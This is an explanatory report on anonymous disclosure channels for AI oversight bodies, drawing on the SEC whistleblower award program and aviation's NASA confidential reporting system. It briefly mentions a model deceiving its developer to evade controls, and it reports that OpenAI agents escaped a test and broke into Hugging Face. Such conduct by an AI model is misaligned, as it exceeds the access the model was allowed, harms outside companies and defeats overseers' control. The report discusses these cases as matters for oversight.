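# Anonymous disclosure channels as evidence sources for AI oversight bodies

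## What an anonymous tip can tell an AI overseer

An anonymous disclosure channel lets a person send information to an authority without the authority learning who sent it. Financial regulators, aviation authorities and newspapers have run such channels for years, and the European Union's AI Office now runs one for artificial intelligence. A tip is unsolicited information about a possible violation or danger. Most people with tips about AI would work at frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They would naturally send their tips to an AI oversight body, which is either a regulator with legal powers over developers or a public safety institute that tests models, usually without such powers.

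AI oversight bodies learn most of what they know about a developer from the developer itself. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes "systemic opacity" in the industry and includes safety practices and pre-deployment testing among the areas where outsiders know too little. It lists whistleblower protection as one of the main ways to learn more than companies disclose.

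### What only insiders can see

Before releasing a model, a developer tests it for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network. The company then chooses which results to publish, and if it leaves out a run that went badly, only staff know about it. According to the Reuters article *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026), a company that discovers alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear duty under American law to disclose it publicly unless there is also a data breach, an effect on investors, harm to consumers or a trigger in the rules of a particular sector.

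Models that a company uses only for its own work are even harder to observe, because customers and journalists never use them. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, partly addresses this by requiring large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months (Kodama and Chen, *Frontier AI safety regulations*, 2026). But the company writes the summary, and officials have little to compare it with. In Britain, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists weak controls on internal deployment as one of ten gaps in the country's AI safety framework.

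A tipster can also report departures from a safety framework, the document in which a developer sets out how it will assess and limit catastrophic risk. SB 53 makes those commitments binding on large developers, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. The framework is public, but outsiders can't tell whether the company followed it because they can't see who signed off on a release or which steps the team skipped.

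Incidents can also stay inside a company even where the law requires a report. Under SB 53, a developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if people face an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The company also decides how to classify what happened. Kodama and Chen note that a model deceiving its developer to evade controls counts as an incident, unless it does so in an evaluation designed to provoke that behaviour. The people who ran the system know whether an episode was such a test or ordinary work that went wrong, but a regulator reading the company's account may not.

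Some incidents become known without a tip because they harm someone outside the company. In July 2026 several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two months later Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, wrote to the minister for AI in the letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) to ask what reporting requirements covered such incidents. If the agents had damaged only OpenAI's own systems, there would have been no outside victim to notice.

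### How anonymity changes a tip

An anonymous report is one whose recipient does not know who sent it. The recipient of a confidential report knows the sender's name and promises not to reveal it. The risks to the source differ, although people often use the two words interchangeably. A confidential source has to trust the recipient's discretion and computer security, since a name on file can leak. An anonymous source has less to fear from the recipient, but anonymity has other disadvantages.

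A researcher at a frontier developer might anonymously send California's Attorney General a single sentence, alleging that the company left a failed safety test out of its report.

Someone who sends an anonymous tip might not have reported at all if they had to give their name. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, drew 30 cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers. They found retaliation in 57 to 67 per cent of cases (the range allows for missing information) and career damage in 43 to 57 per cent. Only 13 per cent of these whistleblowers reported anonymously, which Beri and Baker attribute to their sample, since famous cases tend to involve named people. The sample also leaves out everyone who stayed silent, so it can't show how many more people would come forward if they could do so anonymously. The case for anonymity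 rests on how common retaliation is, and nobody has yet directly measured how anonymity affects reporting in AI.

AI staff have had particular reasons for caution. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) recounts the 2024 news that OpenAI was pressing departing employees to sign sweeping nondisparagement and nondisclosure terms or lose their vested equity. The company apologised and promised not to enforce the terms. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* noted that OpenAI staff could lose large future payouts if dismissed, and that internal reporting channels ran through the company's own legal team.

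Leaving a report unsigned gives a researcher only limited protection. If five people saw the failed test she describes, the company has five suspects. These five are the anonymity set, the people who could have sent the report. Each detail she adds can shrink that set, but those details are also what would let someone check her claim.

The Attorney General's staff will also want to know which model and which test were involved, and whether the engineers fixed the problem and ran the test again. There may be an innocent explanation. Perhaps the test was faulty, or the report described a later version of the model that passed. A confidential source could answer these questions in one phone call. An unsigned letter leaves the office with only its one sentence, unless the sender used a two-way anonymous channel, which lets the recipient question a source without learning who the source is.

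An anonymous tip is also harder to trust. If investigators know the researcher's name, they can confirm that the researcher worked on the evaluation, ask about grudges and take a sworn statement. An anonymous tip gives them only the text, which a competitor or a colleague who misread a chart could also have written. They have to judge it by details they can check, such as the date of the test or where the company keeps the log. A tip they can't confirm may still be true, because the log may be out of their reach. How much effort they should spend on such tips depends on the problems false ones cause and what true ones uncover.

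Despite these weaknesses, the sentence may be enough to serve as a lead, which an investigator can use to decide where to look. Evidence is material that can support a formal finding, and here that would be the test log. Once the Attorney General has obtained the log from the company, the case rests on the log, and the sender's identity matters much less. Anonymity is therefore a bigger problem when the recipient has only the sender's word than when it can obtain the records itself.

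Overseers can question witnesses who testify openly, but not the writer of an unsigned letter. *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026) records that on 13 October 2026 former OpenAI and Anthropic employees told MPs why they had left over safety concerns, and that the MPs put their evidence to company representatives at the same session. But the researcher in the example still has a job she could lose by testifying openly, whereas these witnesses had already left theirs.

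### Who could receive it

The European AI Office supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. It receives developers' reports of serious incidents and has an online tool for whistleblowers. Its enforcement powers were due to begin in August 2026, and officials could use them to pursue a tip about an omitted test.

In California, companies send their incident reports and internal-use summaries to the Office of Emergency Services, while SB 53 names the Attorney General as a recipient for insiders' disclosures. The Attorney General can sue for penalties over, among other things, misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so omitting the test might well be a violation. To find out, somebody would have to compare the tip with what the company told the Office of Emergency Services.

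California's SB 53 also covers dangers that break no rule. Ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report violations. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) point out in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that this did not help the AI employees who spoke up in 2024, because the risks they feared were not yet illegal. Under SB 53, California staff who assess or manage risk can report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe if they have reasonable cause to believe it exists.

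Safety institutes are in a weaker position. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government research body with strong technical staff but no power to compel a company to share a model. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) describes how fragile this voluntary access became in autumn 2026, when the White House reportedly asked developers to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had reviewed them. Access returned after 17 days. Given the researcher's tip, AISI could rerun the test to see whether the model fails, which a prosecutor's office would struggle to do. But it would need the right version of the model, and a second failure would not prove that the company had seen the first.

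AISI's website has a general contact link, but its menu shows no route for insiders' reports. The legal position of someone who writes to it anyway is uncertain. British law protects workers from dismissal and unfair treatment over a disclosure if they meet certain conditions. One is that they use a proper channel, such as their employer or a "prescribed person", a body that the government has listed for the purpose. When the Security Industry Authority joined the list, it told private security workers in *Greater protection for whistleblowing to the SIA now in place* (2026) that they now had greater legal protection in reporting to it.

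The November 2025 version of *Whistleblowing*, the official list of prescribed bodies, had no heading for artificial intelligence. The government added some new bodies on 2 June 2026, but the list's update history does not name them, so it is unclear from that notice whether AISI is one of them. AISI would be an unusual addition, because most prescribed bodies oversee a sector and AISI is not a regulator. An insider who has not found AISI on the current list should assume that a report to it carries weaker protection than a report to a listed body. The Health and Safety Executive is listed for dangers to the public arising from people's work, and a worker can also go to an MP, but neither is obviously suited to judging a failed AI safety test.

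The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* lists federal jobs and guest research among the ways outside experts can get involved. CAISI does not appear to have a public channel for insiders' tips. Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024) asked where an AI whistleblower would go and proposed a voluntary federal reporting hub, probably at NIST. A Californian insider might still have better legal protection when writing to CAISI than a British insider has when writing to AISI, because SB 53 protects disclosures to "a federal authority" and, on a plain reading, CAISI is part of one.

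### Three proposed uses

The most familiar use of tips is in enforcing domestic rules, as in the example of the omitted test. Beri and Baker compare this to the role of tips in financial regulation, where the rules already exist and insiders make it harder to break them unnoticed. Wrongdoing in their sample was usually ongoing, and it had lasted a median of three years in the cases where they knew when it ended, so even a late tip might have shortened it.

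They also propose using tips to enforce export controls on AI chips. The United States has restricted these exports since 2022, but smugglers have still taken chips into China. An insider with useful information may work for a reseller or a shipping firm and know nothing about AI safety. The tip would go to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that enforces the controls, whose staff could compare it with shipping records.

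International agreements to restrain AI development are the most speculative of the three, since they are still proposals. A government that secretly broke one would gain on those that kept it, and a higher chance of exposure would make cheating less attractive. Insiders would also face much greater risks, because a state could retaliate against them. Beri and Baker suggest that American officials could grant S visas, which exist for informants and witnesses, to AI whistleblowers from abroad. These visas would help only people willing to identify themselves to the officials at some point.

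### Four questions for any channel

A whistleblower law can fail to protect the people best placed to report. AIWI (2026), a group that supports AI whistleblowers, welcomed the proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act as a replacement for a patchwork of state laws written for other industries. But Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) warned in the group's analysis of the bill, *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, that it might not protect the outside evaluators whom companies hire to test frontier models.

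Legal protection for whistleblowers mostly starts to work after an employer has retaliated, and someone must then establish the employer's reason. Sayidali and colleagues cite an OpenAI safety executive whom the company fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI gave an unrelated reason, which she denies, and they doubt that many people could prove retaliation. Anonymity can prevent such a dispute as long as the employer cannot identify the source.

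Checking an anonymous tip may require both rerunning a safety test and demanding the company's records, which often fall to different bodies.

A tip could lead to a fine, a private word with the company, or nothing that the sender ever hears about. People seem to think about this before they write. In at least 40 per cent of Beri and Baker's cases, the whistleblower had to overcome doubts that anyone would act on the report.

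## The SEC's program of paid tips

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, pays people whose tips help it win large cases. A source can stay anonymous through most of the process and still collect the money. Congress created the program in the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024), the agency had by then awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 people. Beri and Baker treat the program as a model for a future AI whistleblower office.

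### From tip to award

Suppose an accountant at a listed company finds that her employer has been recording sales that never took place. She can file a tip on the SEC's website, or mail or fax Form TCR ("tip, complaint or referral"). To be eligible for an award, she must declare under penalty of perjury that the information is true to the best of her knowledge (Rule 21F-9, Code of Federal Regulations, 2022). The SEC's *Filing Guidance and Confidentiality* lists what to include: who was involved, how, when and why it happened, and any relevant documents.

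A tip goes first to the Office of Market Intelligence, a unit of the enforcement division that sorts tips into those to drop, refer or investigate. At least two SEC attorneys evaluate each one, according to *What happens after I submit a tip to the SEC Whistleblower Office*, a 2018 guide in the National Law Review. If a tip is specific, credible and timely, they pass it to investigators in a regional office, a specialist unit or headquarters. It can also prompt an examination, in which SEC staff inspect a financial firm without yet accusing it of anything.

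Investigators may need the accountant's help for years. She can explain how the false sales moved through the books and tell them which documents to demand.

If the case ends in sanctions of more than $1 million, the SEC posts a notice on its website and the accountant has 90 days to claim an award. The SEC (2024) described the next steps in a letter to Senator Charles Grassley. Attorneys in its Office of the Whistleblower ask the investigators how they used the tip. A panel of enforcement staff then proposes an award or a denial, which the accountant can contest before the Commission makes a final decision. If the Commission refuses to pay, she can appeal to a federal court.

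An award must total between 10 and 30 per cent of the money the SEC collects. If the maximum award would be $5 million or less, the SEC normally pays the full 30 per cent, unless the whistleblower took part in the misconduct, delayed unreasonably or gave little help. In larger cases, the percentage depends mainly on how significant the information was and how much the whistleblower helped. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) records that the Commission cut eight awards that year for delay and four for involvement in the misconduct.

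The SEC pays awards from a fund financed by securities violators' penalties, so Congress does not have to vote a budget for them each year. Each award is a percentage of the money collected, so a whistleblower receives nothing if the SEC collects nothing. In one 2025 case, a whistleblower had identified key witnesses and helped staff prepare subpoenas but received no payment because the SEC had not collected any money from the defendants by the time of the final order.

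### How an anonymous source gets paid

The accountant can keep her name from the SEC if she hires a lawyer to file the tip for her. She fills in Form TCR, signs it under penalty of perjury and gives it to the lawyer, who keeps the signed copy. The lawyer then submits the information and certifies four things to the SEC:

- the lawyer has verified the client's identity;
- the lawyer has reviewed the signed form, and it is true, correct and complete to the best of the lawyer's knowledge;
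- the client has given consent, which she cannot waive, for the lawyer to hand over the signed form if the SEC suspects that she knowingly lied;
- the lawyer accepts a legal duty to hand it over within seven calendar days of such a request.

The SEC (2010) proposed the perjury declaration and the lawyer's identity check to deter false submissions. An anonymous source who lies therefore faces much the same legal risk as a named one, even though the SEC doesn't know who she is.

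The agency learns her name if it has those suspicions, or when she wants to be paid. Under Rule 21F-7, which FindLaw reproduces as it stood in January 2025, she must disclose her identity, and the SEC must verify it, before the SEC pays any award. She can remain anonymous during the investigation, but becomes a confidential source if she collects. Someone who sends an unsigned letter without a lawyer may still give investigators a good lead, but does not qualify for an award.

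Confidentiality also has limits. The SEC may have to give a defendant information that identifies the whistleblower when it brings a case, and it may share such information with prosecutors and other regulators, including foreign ones. It discloses less to the public. When it awarded more than $50 million in April 2026 to someone who had reported a company for misleading investors, the order named neither the recipient nor the company, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Awards Whistleblower Over $50 Million for Enforcement Tip* (2026). The agency typically also blacks out the award percentage and the case name, because a reader could combine such details to identify the whistleblower.

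The lawyer also lets investigators communicate with the accountant without learning who she is. If they don't understand her spreadsheet, they can send questions to the lawyer, who passes them on and returns her answers. An AI regulator could copy this arrangement without building any new technology. It would need lawyers willing to take such clients, and the clients would have to trust those lawyers, whose files would contain their names.

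### What the tip counts show

The SEC received about 27,000 whistleblower tips in the fiscal year ending September 2025. About 12,000 of them came from two people. The same two sent more than 14,000 the year before, when the total was about 25,000. Excluding their tips, the number rose from roughly 11,000 to 15,000, or by more than a third, while the total rose by only 8 per cent. An agency that planned its staffing from the total would have missed most of the growth in tips from everyone else.

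The SEC has not said whether any of the 12,000 tips had merit. It can permanently bar a person who makes three or more frivolous claims for awards, and it barred five claimants in fiscal 2025. But the rule applies only to award claims, so it does not stop someone who floods the office with tips without claiming an award.

Whistleblower tips are only part of what the SEC has to read. The law firm Orrick (2026) reports that the agency received a record 53,753 tips, complaints and referrals in fiscal 2025, nearly 19 per cent more than in the previous year.

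The SEC awarded just over $60 million to 48 people in fiscal 2025. The following year it made 65 awards worth more than $158 million, according to *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026).

Dividing the 48 people by the 27,000 tips gives about one in 560, but this ratio doesn't measure the substantiation rate, which is the share of reports that an investigation confirms in whole or in part. Most of the people paid in 2025 had sent their tips in earlier years, since an award comes only after an investigation, a sanction, a claim period and several reviews. A true tip may also earn no award. The accountant's tip might lead to a penalty of $800,000, which is too small for an award, or the SEC might already have had the same information from someone else. The SEC denied awards to 275 people in fiscal 2025, some of whom may well have told the truth. Its reasons included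 that people had come forward only after officials asked them for the information.

Award figures also vary with how the SEC handles claims. In the first quarter of fiscal 2026, it denied all 24 claims it decided, according to *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026* from Whistleblower Network News, an outlet that campaigns for whistleblowers. By the end of the fiscal year, it had made 65 awards. That change is not evidence that tips became more reliable. The dollar totals vary even more because a few cases dominate them. Part-way through the year, three people accounted for nearly 90 per cent of the $88 million awarded so far, according to a calculation in the outlet's *SEC Whistleblower Awards Reach Historic Low in Award Size*.

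To measure a substantiation rate, the SEC would have to follow every tip from one year to its conclusion and record how many its investigators confirmed. The rate can't be calculated from the agency's public figures. Orrick mentions 1,095 matters that the SEC investigated and closed without enforcement in fiscal 2025, but one matter may involve several tips or none, and investigators can close a case because they lack the evidence to prove a true allegation. *Going Darker*, in the University of Illinois Law Review, criticises the SEC for citing whistleblower anonymity as a reason to withhold data that could not identify anyone.

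An AI oversight body would have a better excuse than the SEC for withholding data. The SEC deals with thousands of companies, so a count of tips about accounting fraud identifies nobody. There are only a few frontier developers, so a report of one confirmed tip about biological weapons testing might lead a company to question a small team. The body could reduce this risk by publishing totals that cover several years and aren't broken down by company.

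### Sifting the tips, and the Madoff warnings

Critics have long argued that the SEC has too few people to sift its tips. Beri and Baker cite the complaint that a team of 30 to 50 handles tens of thousands a year, and the SEC's letter to Grassley gives similar figures. In April 2024 the Office of Market Intelligence had 22 full-time attorneys below its managers, plus a handful of accountants, market specialists and other staff. It had processed more than 40,000 submissions in fiscal 2023, or about 1,800 per attorney. That is about seven every working day, and twice as many if two attorneys read each one.

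Many submissions probably take little time, especially repeats from the same sender. But an attorney with an hour or so for each tip will struggle to tell a complicated fraud from a misunderstanding. Rewards also create legal work. The separate Office of the Whistleblower had 16 attorneys on the same date, and the SEC wrote that much of the office's work was assessing claims for awards. A new AI office that promised rewards would need to hire people both to review tips and to assess claims.

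The best-known case of a true tip that produced no result is that of Bernard Madoff, a prominent New York financier who ran a Ponzi scheme, paying earlier clients with money from later ones. Harry Markopolos, an analyst at a rival investment firm, first warned the SEC in 2000. He had no access to Madoff's records, but he had studied the published returns and concluded that the trading strategy Madoff described could not have produced them. In 2005 he sent the agency a long memo that listed his reasons and called the business a fraud. When Madoff confessed in December 2008, his clients' statements showed about $65 billion, most of which did not exist.

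The SEC's inspector general reported in 2009 that the agency had received six substantive complaints about Madoff since 1992. Staff conducted three examinations and two investigations but never confirmed his trades with an independent party. In 2006 Madoff gave them the number of his account at the clearing house where his clients' securities should have been, but they did not check it. Staff had also discounted Markopolos because he was neither an employee of Madoff's nor an investor.

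Markopolos had signed his name and offered to help, so anonymity wasn't the obstacle. The investigators gave too much weight to who he was and too little to his claim, which one inquiry could have settled. An AI regulator with an unsigned tip about a missing safety test would face a similar choice and might also find an outside record to check, such as the invoices of the contractor who ran the test.

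People remember the Madoff case because the tip was right, so it doesn't show how many equally detailed memos were wrong or how much time an agency would have spent checking them all. But the SEC staff did spend time on this memo. They ran two investigations that skipped the decisive check, which took more time than a single investigation that included it would have.

Today an analyst like Markopolos could claim an award. The SEC counts "independent analysis" of public information as original if it reveals something not generally known. About 38 per cent of the people it paid in fiscal 2024 were outsiders, but only four of that year's awards were based on analysis alone, compared with 37 based on the whistleblower's first-hand knowledge.

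### Evidence that tips and rewards help

Researchers have tried to measure what whistleblowers contribute beyond the single case of Markopolos. In *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (2018), Call, Martin and colleagues matched employees' complaints to the US government with enforcement cases over false financial statements. In cases involving a whistleblower, companies and their employees paid larger penalties, executives went to prison for longer and regulators began proceedings sooner.

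This is a comparison between cases, so it can't fully separate the effect of the whistleblower from the seriousness of the fraud. Employees may be more willing to report the worst schemes, which would bring heavier penalties anyway. The comparison also doesn't show that paying people produces more or better tips.

Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos come closer to that question in *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (2021). They studied the False Claims Act, under which a private person can sue a company for defrauding the government and keep part of what the government recovers. Court rulings had changed how much whistleblowers could expect to gain in some parts of the country, so they compared those places with others where the incentive stayed the same. Stronger incentives led to more lawsuits. The government also investigated for longer, it joined a larger share of the suits, and a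 larger share ended in settlements. If money had mainly attracted weak claims, those shares should have fallen.

Unlike the SEC's program, the False Claims Act requires a whistleblower to bring a lawsuit, usually with a lawyer who has already judged the case worth pursuing. That probably filters out many poor claims that an online form would not. The result is therefore stronger evidence for paying for screened tips than for paying for tips in general.

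Judging by the SEC's own data, tips help with open cases as well as start new ones. Of the 47 people it paid in fiscal 2024, 27 had prompted a new investigation or examination, and 20 had contributed significantly to one already open. An AI regulator should therefore consider a tip even if it is already investigating the company, because an insider may know which of thousands of documents to ask for.

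### Paying for tips about AI

Beri and Baker found that at least 87 per cent of the whistleblowers in their 30 well-known cases had a moral motive. Markopolos was the only one whose sole motive might have been money. Beri and Baker don't take this as evidence against rewards, since only four of the 30 had used a legal process that could have paid them. They also cite a review by Wallmeier (2023), which found that rewards made people in experiments more likely to report wrongdoing. It found conflicting evidence on whether payment weakens moral motives.

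One objection is that rewards will also attract false tips. Beri and Baker reply that the number of false tips matters less than how often they succeed. If a regulator regularly fined innocent companies because of false tips, a company would gain little by obeying the law, since it might be fined anyway. False tips that the office discards don't have this effect. The argument is sound about companies' incentives, but it assumes the office has enough staff to discard false tips correctly, and Beri and Baker themselves ask for more generous staffing than the SEC has. How an agency should handle large numbers of false reports is a separate problem.

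The greater difficulty for AI is the size of the fines. The SEC pays awards only when sanctions exceed $1 million. California's SB 53 caps the fine for a single violation at $1 million, so under the same rule a single violation could never earn an award. Even without the threshold, an award of 10 to 30 per cent of the maximum fine would be $100,000 to $300,000, and the researcher who reported the violation might give up far more in salary and shares. Beri and Baker mention Sam Altman's claim that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million.

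They recommend paying AI whistleblowers a higher percentage than the SEC does, unless the sanctions are large enough to make up the difference. But they point out that an award should always be smaller than the sanction. Otherwise a company and an employee could break the law together, have the employee report it and share the profit. A $1 million fine would therefore limit the award to less than $1 million, which is not comparable to a senior researcher's pay.

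The SEC has much more to share out, having obtained orders for $1.095 billion in fiscal 2026 (SEC, 2026). The European Union's AI Act does not offer rewards, but its fines are closer to that scale, at up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover for providers of general-purpose models. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine would be €300 million, and an award on the SEC's terms would be between €30 million and €90 million.

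Small fines could also keep whistleblowers from reporting anonymously through a lawyer. Lawyers who represent SEC whistleblowers commonly work for a share of the award, so a client with a strong case may pay nothing upfront. Few lawyers would accept a share of $100,000 for years of work. An AI regulator that wanted to copy the SEC's procedure might have to pay for the lawyers itself or support a charity that employs them.

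Some of the most valuable tips about AI would lead to no fine. An employee might report that a model had shown a dangerous ability that no rule required the company to prevent. Britain's AI Security Institute could learn a great deal from such a tip, but there would be no fine to fund a reward. A government could instead offer fixed sums based on how useful the information was. It would need a budget for these, and officials would have to decide what a warning was worth without a court's penalty to guide them.

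People with tips about AI companies can already use the SEC's program where investors are involved. For example, lying about safety tests to raise money could be securities fraud. The SEC also forbids companies from obstructing people who want to report to it, and whistleblowers relied on this rule in their 2024 complaint about OpenAI's employment agreements. In fiscal 2024 the agency brought 11 cases over such obstruction, including one in which a J.P. Morgan company agreed to pay $18 million.

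None of this guarantees that a source stays anonymous. Of the four people in Beri and Baker's sample who sought anonymity, two were later exposed. They were Chelsea Manning and Reality Winner, who leaked government secrets to WikiLeaks and The Intercept respectively. Leaking secrets to a publisher is quite different from sending a regulator a tip through a lawyer. Four cases are also too few to estimate a failure rate, and lists of famous whistleblowers probably miss many sources whose anonymity held.

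Percentage awards are better suited to tips about smuggled AI chips. American export law allows fines of up to twice the value of an illegal transaction, so the maximum fine grows with the value of the shipment. In 2025 Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would create a reward program for such tips at the Bureau of Industry and Security. As in the SEC's program, an informant would receive between 10 and 30 per cent of the fine. If a tip exposed a $100 million shipment and the government collected the maximum fine, the award would be at least $20 million. An informant would first need to confirm that Congress had enacted the bill, because its introduction alone did not entitle anyone to a reward.

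The fine might be hard to collect, because smugglers can trade through a shell company that has no assets by the time officials reach it. An informant whose tip was accurate might then receive nothing, even though the government learned how the chips left the country, which may be worth more to it than the fine. A minimum payment for tips that stop a shipment would reward the informant for that information.

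## Aviation's confidential reports and the FAA hotline

Congress revised the airline whistleblower law in May 2024 but did not add a reward program like the one the Department of Transportation has for car safety tips (Schweller, 2024, *FAA Reauthorization Act Tweaks Airline Safety Whistleblower Protections*). Aviation workers still send more than 100,000 safety reports a year without payment. Most go to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA runs for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US civil aviation regulator. NASA removes the names, and with narrow exceptions the FAA cannot use the reports to punish anyone. The FAA also has its own hotline and whistleblower office, where a report can lead to an investigation and a penalty.

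### Why NASA receives the reports

On 1 December 1974, TWA flight 514 was approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, in cloud. The crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. Investigators learned that six weeks earlier a crew from another airline had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline had warned its own pilots, but according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

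The FAA set up a reporting program in the spring of 1975, but pilots had to report their own mistakes to the agency that could fine them or suspend their certificates to fly. By August the FAA had agreed to let NASA receive and process the reports. According to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the circular that sets out the current rules, the FAA expected more people to report if a third party kept their identities from the agency. NASA had no power to punish pilots, and it had researchers who studied human error. It opened its reporting system on 15 April 1976, and the FAA helps pay for it.

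The FAA has also promised not to ask NASA for any report, or for anything else that might reveal who was involved in an incident. NASA has promised not to hand such information over. As of 2021, the FAA knew of no breach of confidentiality since NASA began running the system.

### From report to alert

If a captain misreads a chart and descends below her assigned altitude before a controller corrects her, she can report the mistake to NASA online or on a paper form. The form has an identification strip at the top for her name and contact details, and space below for her to describe what happened.

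Two analysts read the report within five working days and decide how much more work it needs, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. The analysts are mostly retired controllers and mechanics, and active or retired pilots. NASA does not let them hold continuing jobs with the FAA or an airline. If the captain's first officer and the controller also file reports, the analysts combine the three accounts into one record.

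An analyst may then telephone the captain to ask about details missing from her report. She might explain that two altitudes were printed close together on the chart, or that she was at the end of a long shift. The analyst adds the captain's answers to the record.

NASA then stamps the identification strip with the date and returns it to the captain without keeping a copy. Analysts delete anything else in the report that could identify her or the other people and companies in it, and they destroy the original once the final version is ready. The report is therefore confidential when it arrives and anonymous soon afterwards, even to NASA. Unlike an anonymous SEC whistleblower, whose lawyer keeps her signed form, the captain leaves no name on file, so nobody can ask her further questions after NASA returns the strip.

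If a report describes a hazard that needs fixing, NASA sends an alert message, without names, to an organisation that can act on it, but NASA cannot order anyone to act. After one alert in 2023, the FAA found that a chart used by pilots and a chart used by controllers showed different directions for a holding pattern, the loop that aircraft fly while they wait, and arranged to correct the charts. After another alert, about confusing markings at Los Angeles airport, the airport replied that the area met the required standards. An inspector looking for violations would therefore have had no reason to request a change, but the airport decided to enlarge a painted "X" and move it closer to the runway so that pilots would not mistake the closed pavement for a taxiway.

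NASA puts a selection of the reports into a searchable public database. The FAA's *Business Rules* for the data put the share at less than 20 per cent. NASA also publishes extracts in a monthly newsletter so that pilots can learn from other crews' mistakes.

The system received 106,087 reports in 2023, about 408 every working day. By April 2026, NASA was generally receiving more than 10,000 a month and had collected over 2.3 million since 1976. In February 2026, a quieter month, NASA received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts, about one for every 246 reports. Reports that don't lead to alerts may still be useful to researchers, or to an analyst who sees the same problem again a year later.

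### What immunity the reporter gets

A federal aviation regulation forbids the FAA from using an ASRS report, or information derived from one, in enforcement action. But if the FAA learns about the captain's mistake another way, for instance from the controller who corrected her, it can investigate and may conclude that she broke the rules.

Under an FAA circular, the agency will not fine a pilot or suspend her certificate for a violation she reported to NASA if she meets four conditions. The violation must have been inadvertent. It must not have involved a crime, an accident or conduct that shows she is unqualified to fly. The FAA must not have found her in violation of aviation law in the previous five years. And she must prove that she reported the incident to NASA within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when she became aware of it or should have.

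The pilot uses the stamped strip to show the FAA that she filed a report, but the agency doesn't get to read the report. AOPA, a pilots' association, points out in *NASA ASRS Reports* that pilots can claim this waiver even if the FAA already knows about the violation. So a pilot who has just heard from a controller that she may be in trouble has a strong reason to write to NASA that evening. The FAA may know from the controller that she flew too low, and NASA may learn the reason from her report.

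The waiver covers only the FAA's penalties, so if the captain worries about what her airline would do, she has to rely on NASA to keep her name secret.

Neither protection extends to accidents or crimes. NASA tells people not to send it reports of events such as hijackings, bomb threats or drug running. If one arrives anyway, NASA passes it on with the sender's name attached. Reports of crimes go to the Department of Justice and the FAA, and reports of accidents go to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes. If a pilot deliberately commits a violation that is neither a crime nor an accident, the FAA still can't use her report against her, but she gets no waiver if the agency learns of the violation elsewhere.

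### Why the reports can't be counted or used to punish

NASA does not check whether reports are true. The FAA warns users of the database that nobody investigates the reports, except those that lead to alerts. It gives the example of turbulence, where even senior pilots' estimates of how far their aircraft dropped often differ considerably from the flight recorder's figures.

The number of reports is also a poor guide to how often something happens. The system received about 400 reports a month in its early days and 8,841 a month in 2023, which doesn't mean flying had become 22 times more dangerous. Reports fell by 39 per cent between 2019 and 2020, but the pandemic had grounded much of the world's fleet, so the fall isn't evidence that flying became safer.

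Some groups also report much more than others. Pilots sent 69 per cent of the reports in February 2026, and mechanics sent 3 per cent. Mechanics may make fewer mistakes, but they may also have heard less about the system or see less reason to use it. The waiver probably skews the reports towards mistakes the FAA could penalise. To work out how common a problem is, an analyst would need to know how many people saw it but did not report it. For these reasons the FAA advises against using the data to measure trends. It considers the data very effective for finding hazards, and a single report was enough to prompt a check of the paint in Los Angeles.

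NASA accepts that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented. It credits the reports with helping to shape some important rules, including the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans non-essential activity in the cockpit during critical parts of a flight. NASA is assessing its own program here, but the regulator that made the rule did have access to the reports.

The deletions that protect the captain also make her report almost useless for enforcement. If she had blamed her airline for giving her an illegally long shift, NASA would have removed the airline's name along with hers. An FAA inspector who read the result would not know which company to visit or whom to interview, and the original report would no longer exist. Anyone who wants the FAA to act against a particular company has to report it to the FAA directly.

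### The hotline and the whistleblower office

The FAA's Office of Audit and Evaluation runs the agency's hotline, which takes reports from aviation workers, FAA staff and the public about safety problems, broken rules and misconduct within the agency. In the fiscal year ending September 2022, the hotline made more than 5,500 referrals to other parts of the FAA for investigation or other action, according to the FAA's *Annual Report to Congress* (2023).

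People can contact the hotline anonymously or confidentially. The FAA (2022) sets out the procedure in an order to its staff. Someone who leaves no contact details receives no acknowledgement and never hears the result. If their report is too vague to investigate, the hotline's analyst can't ask for more detail and may close it.

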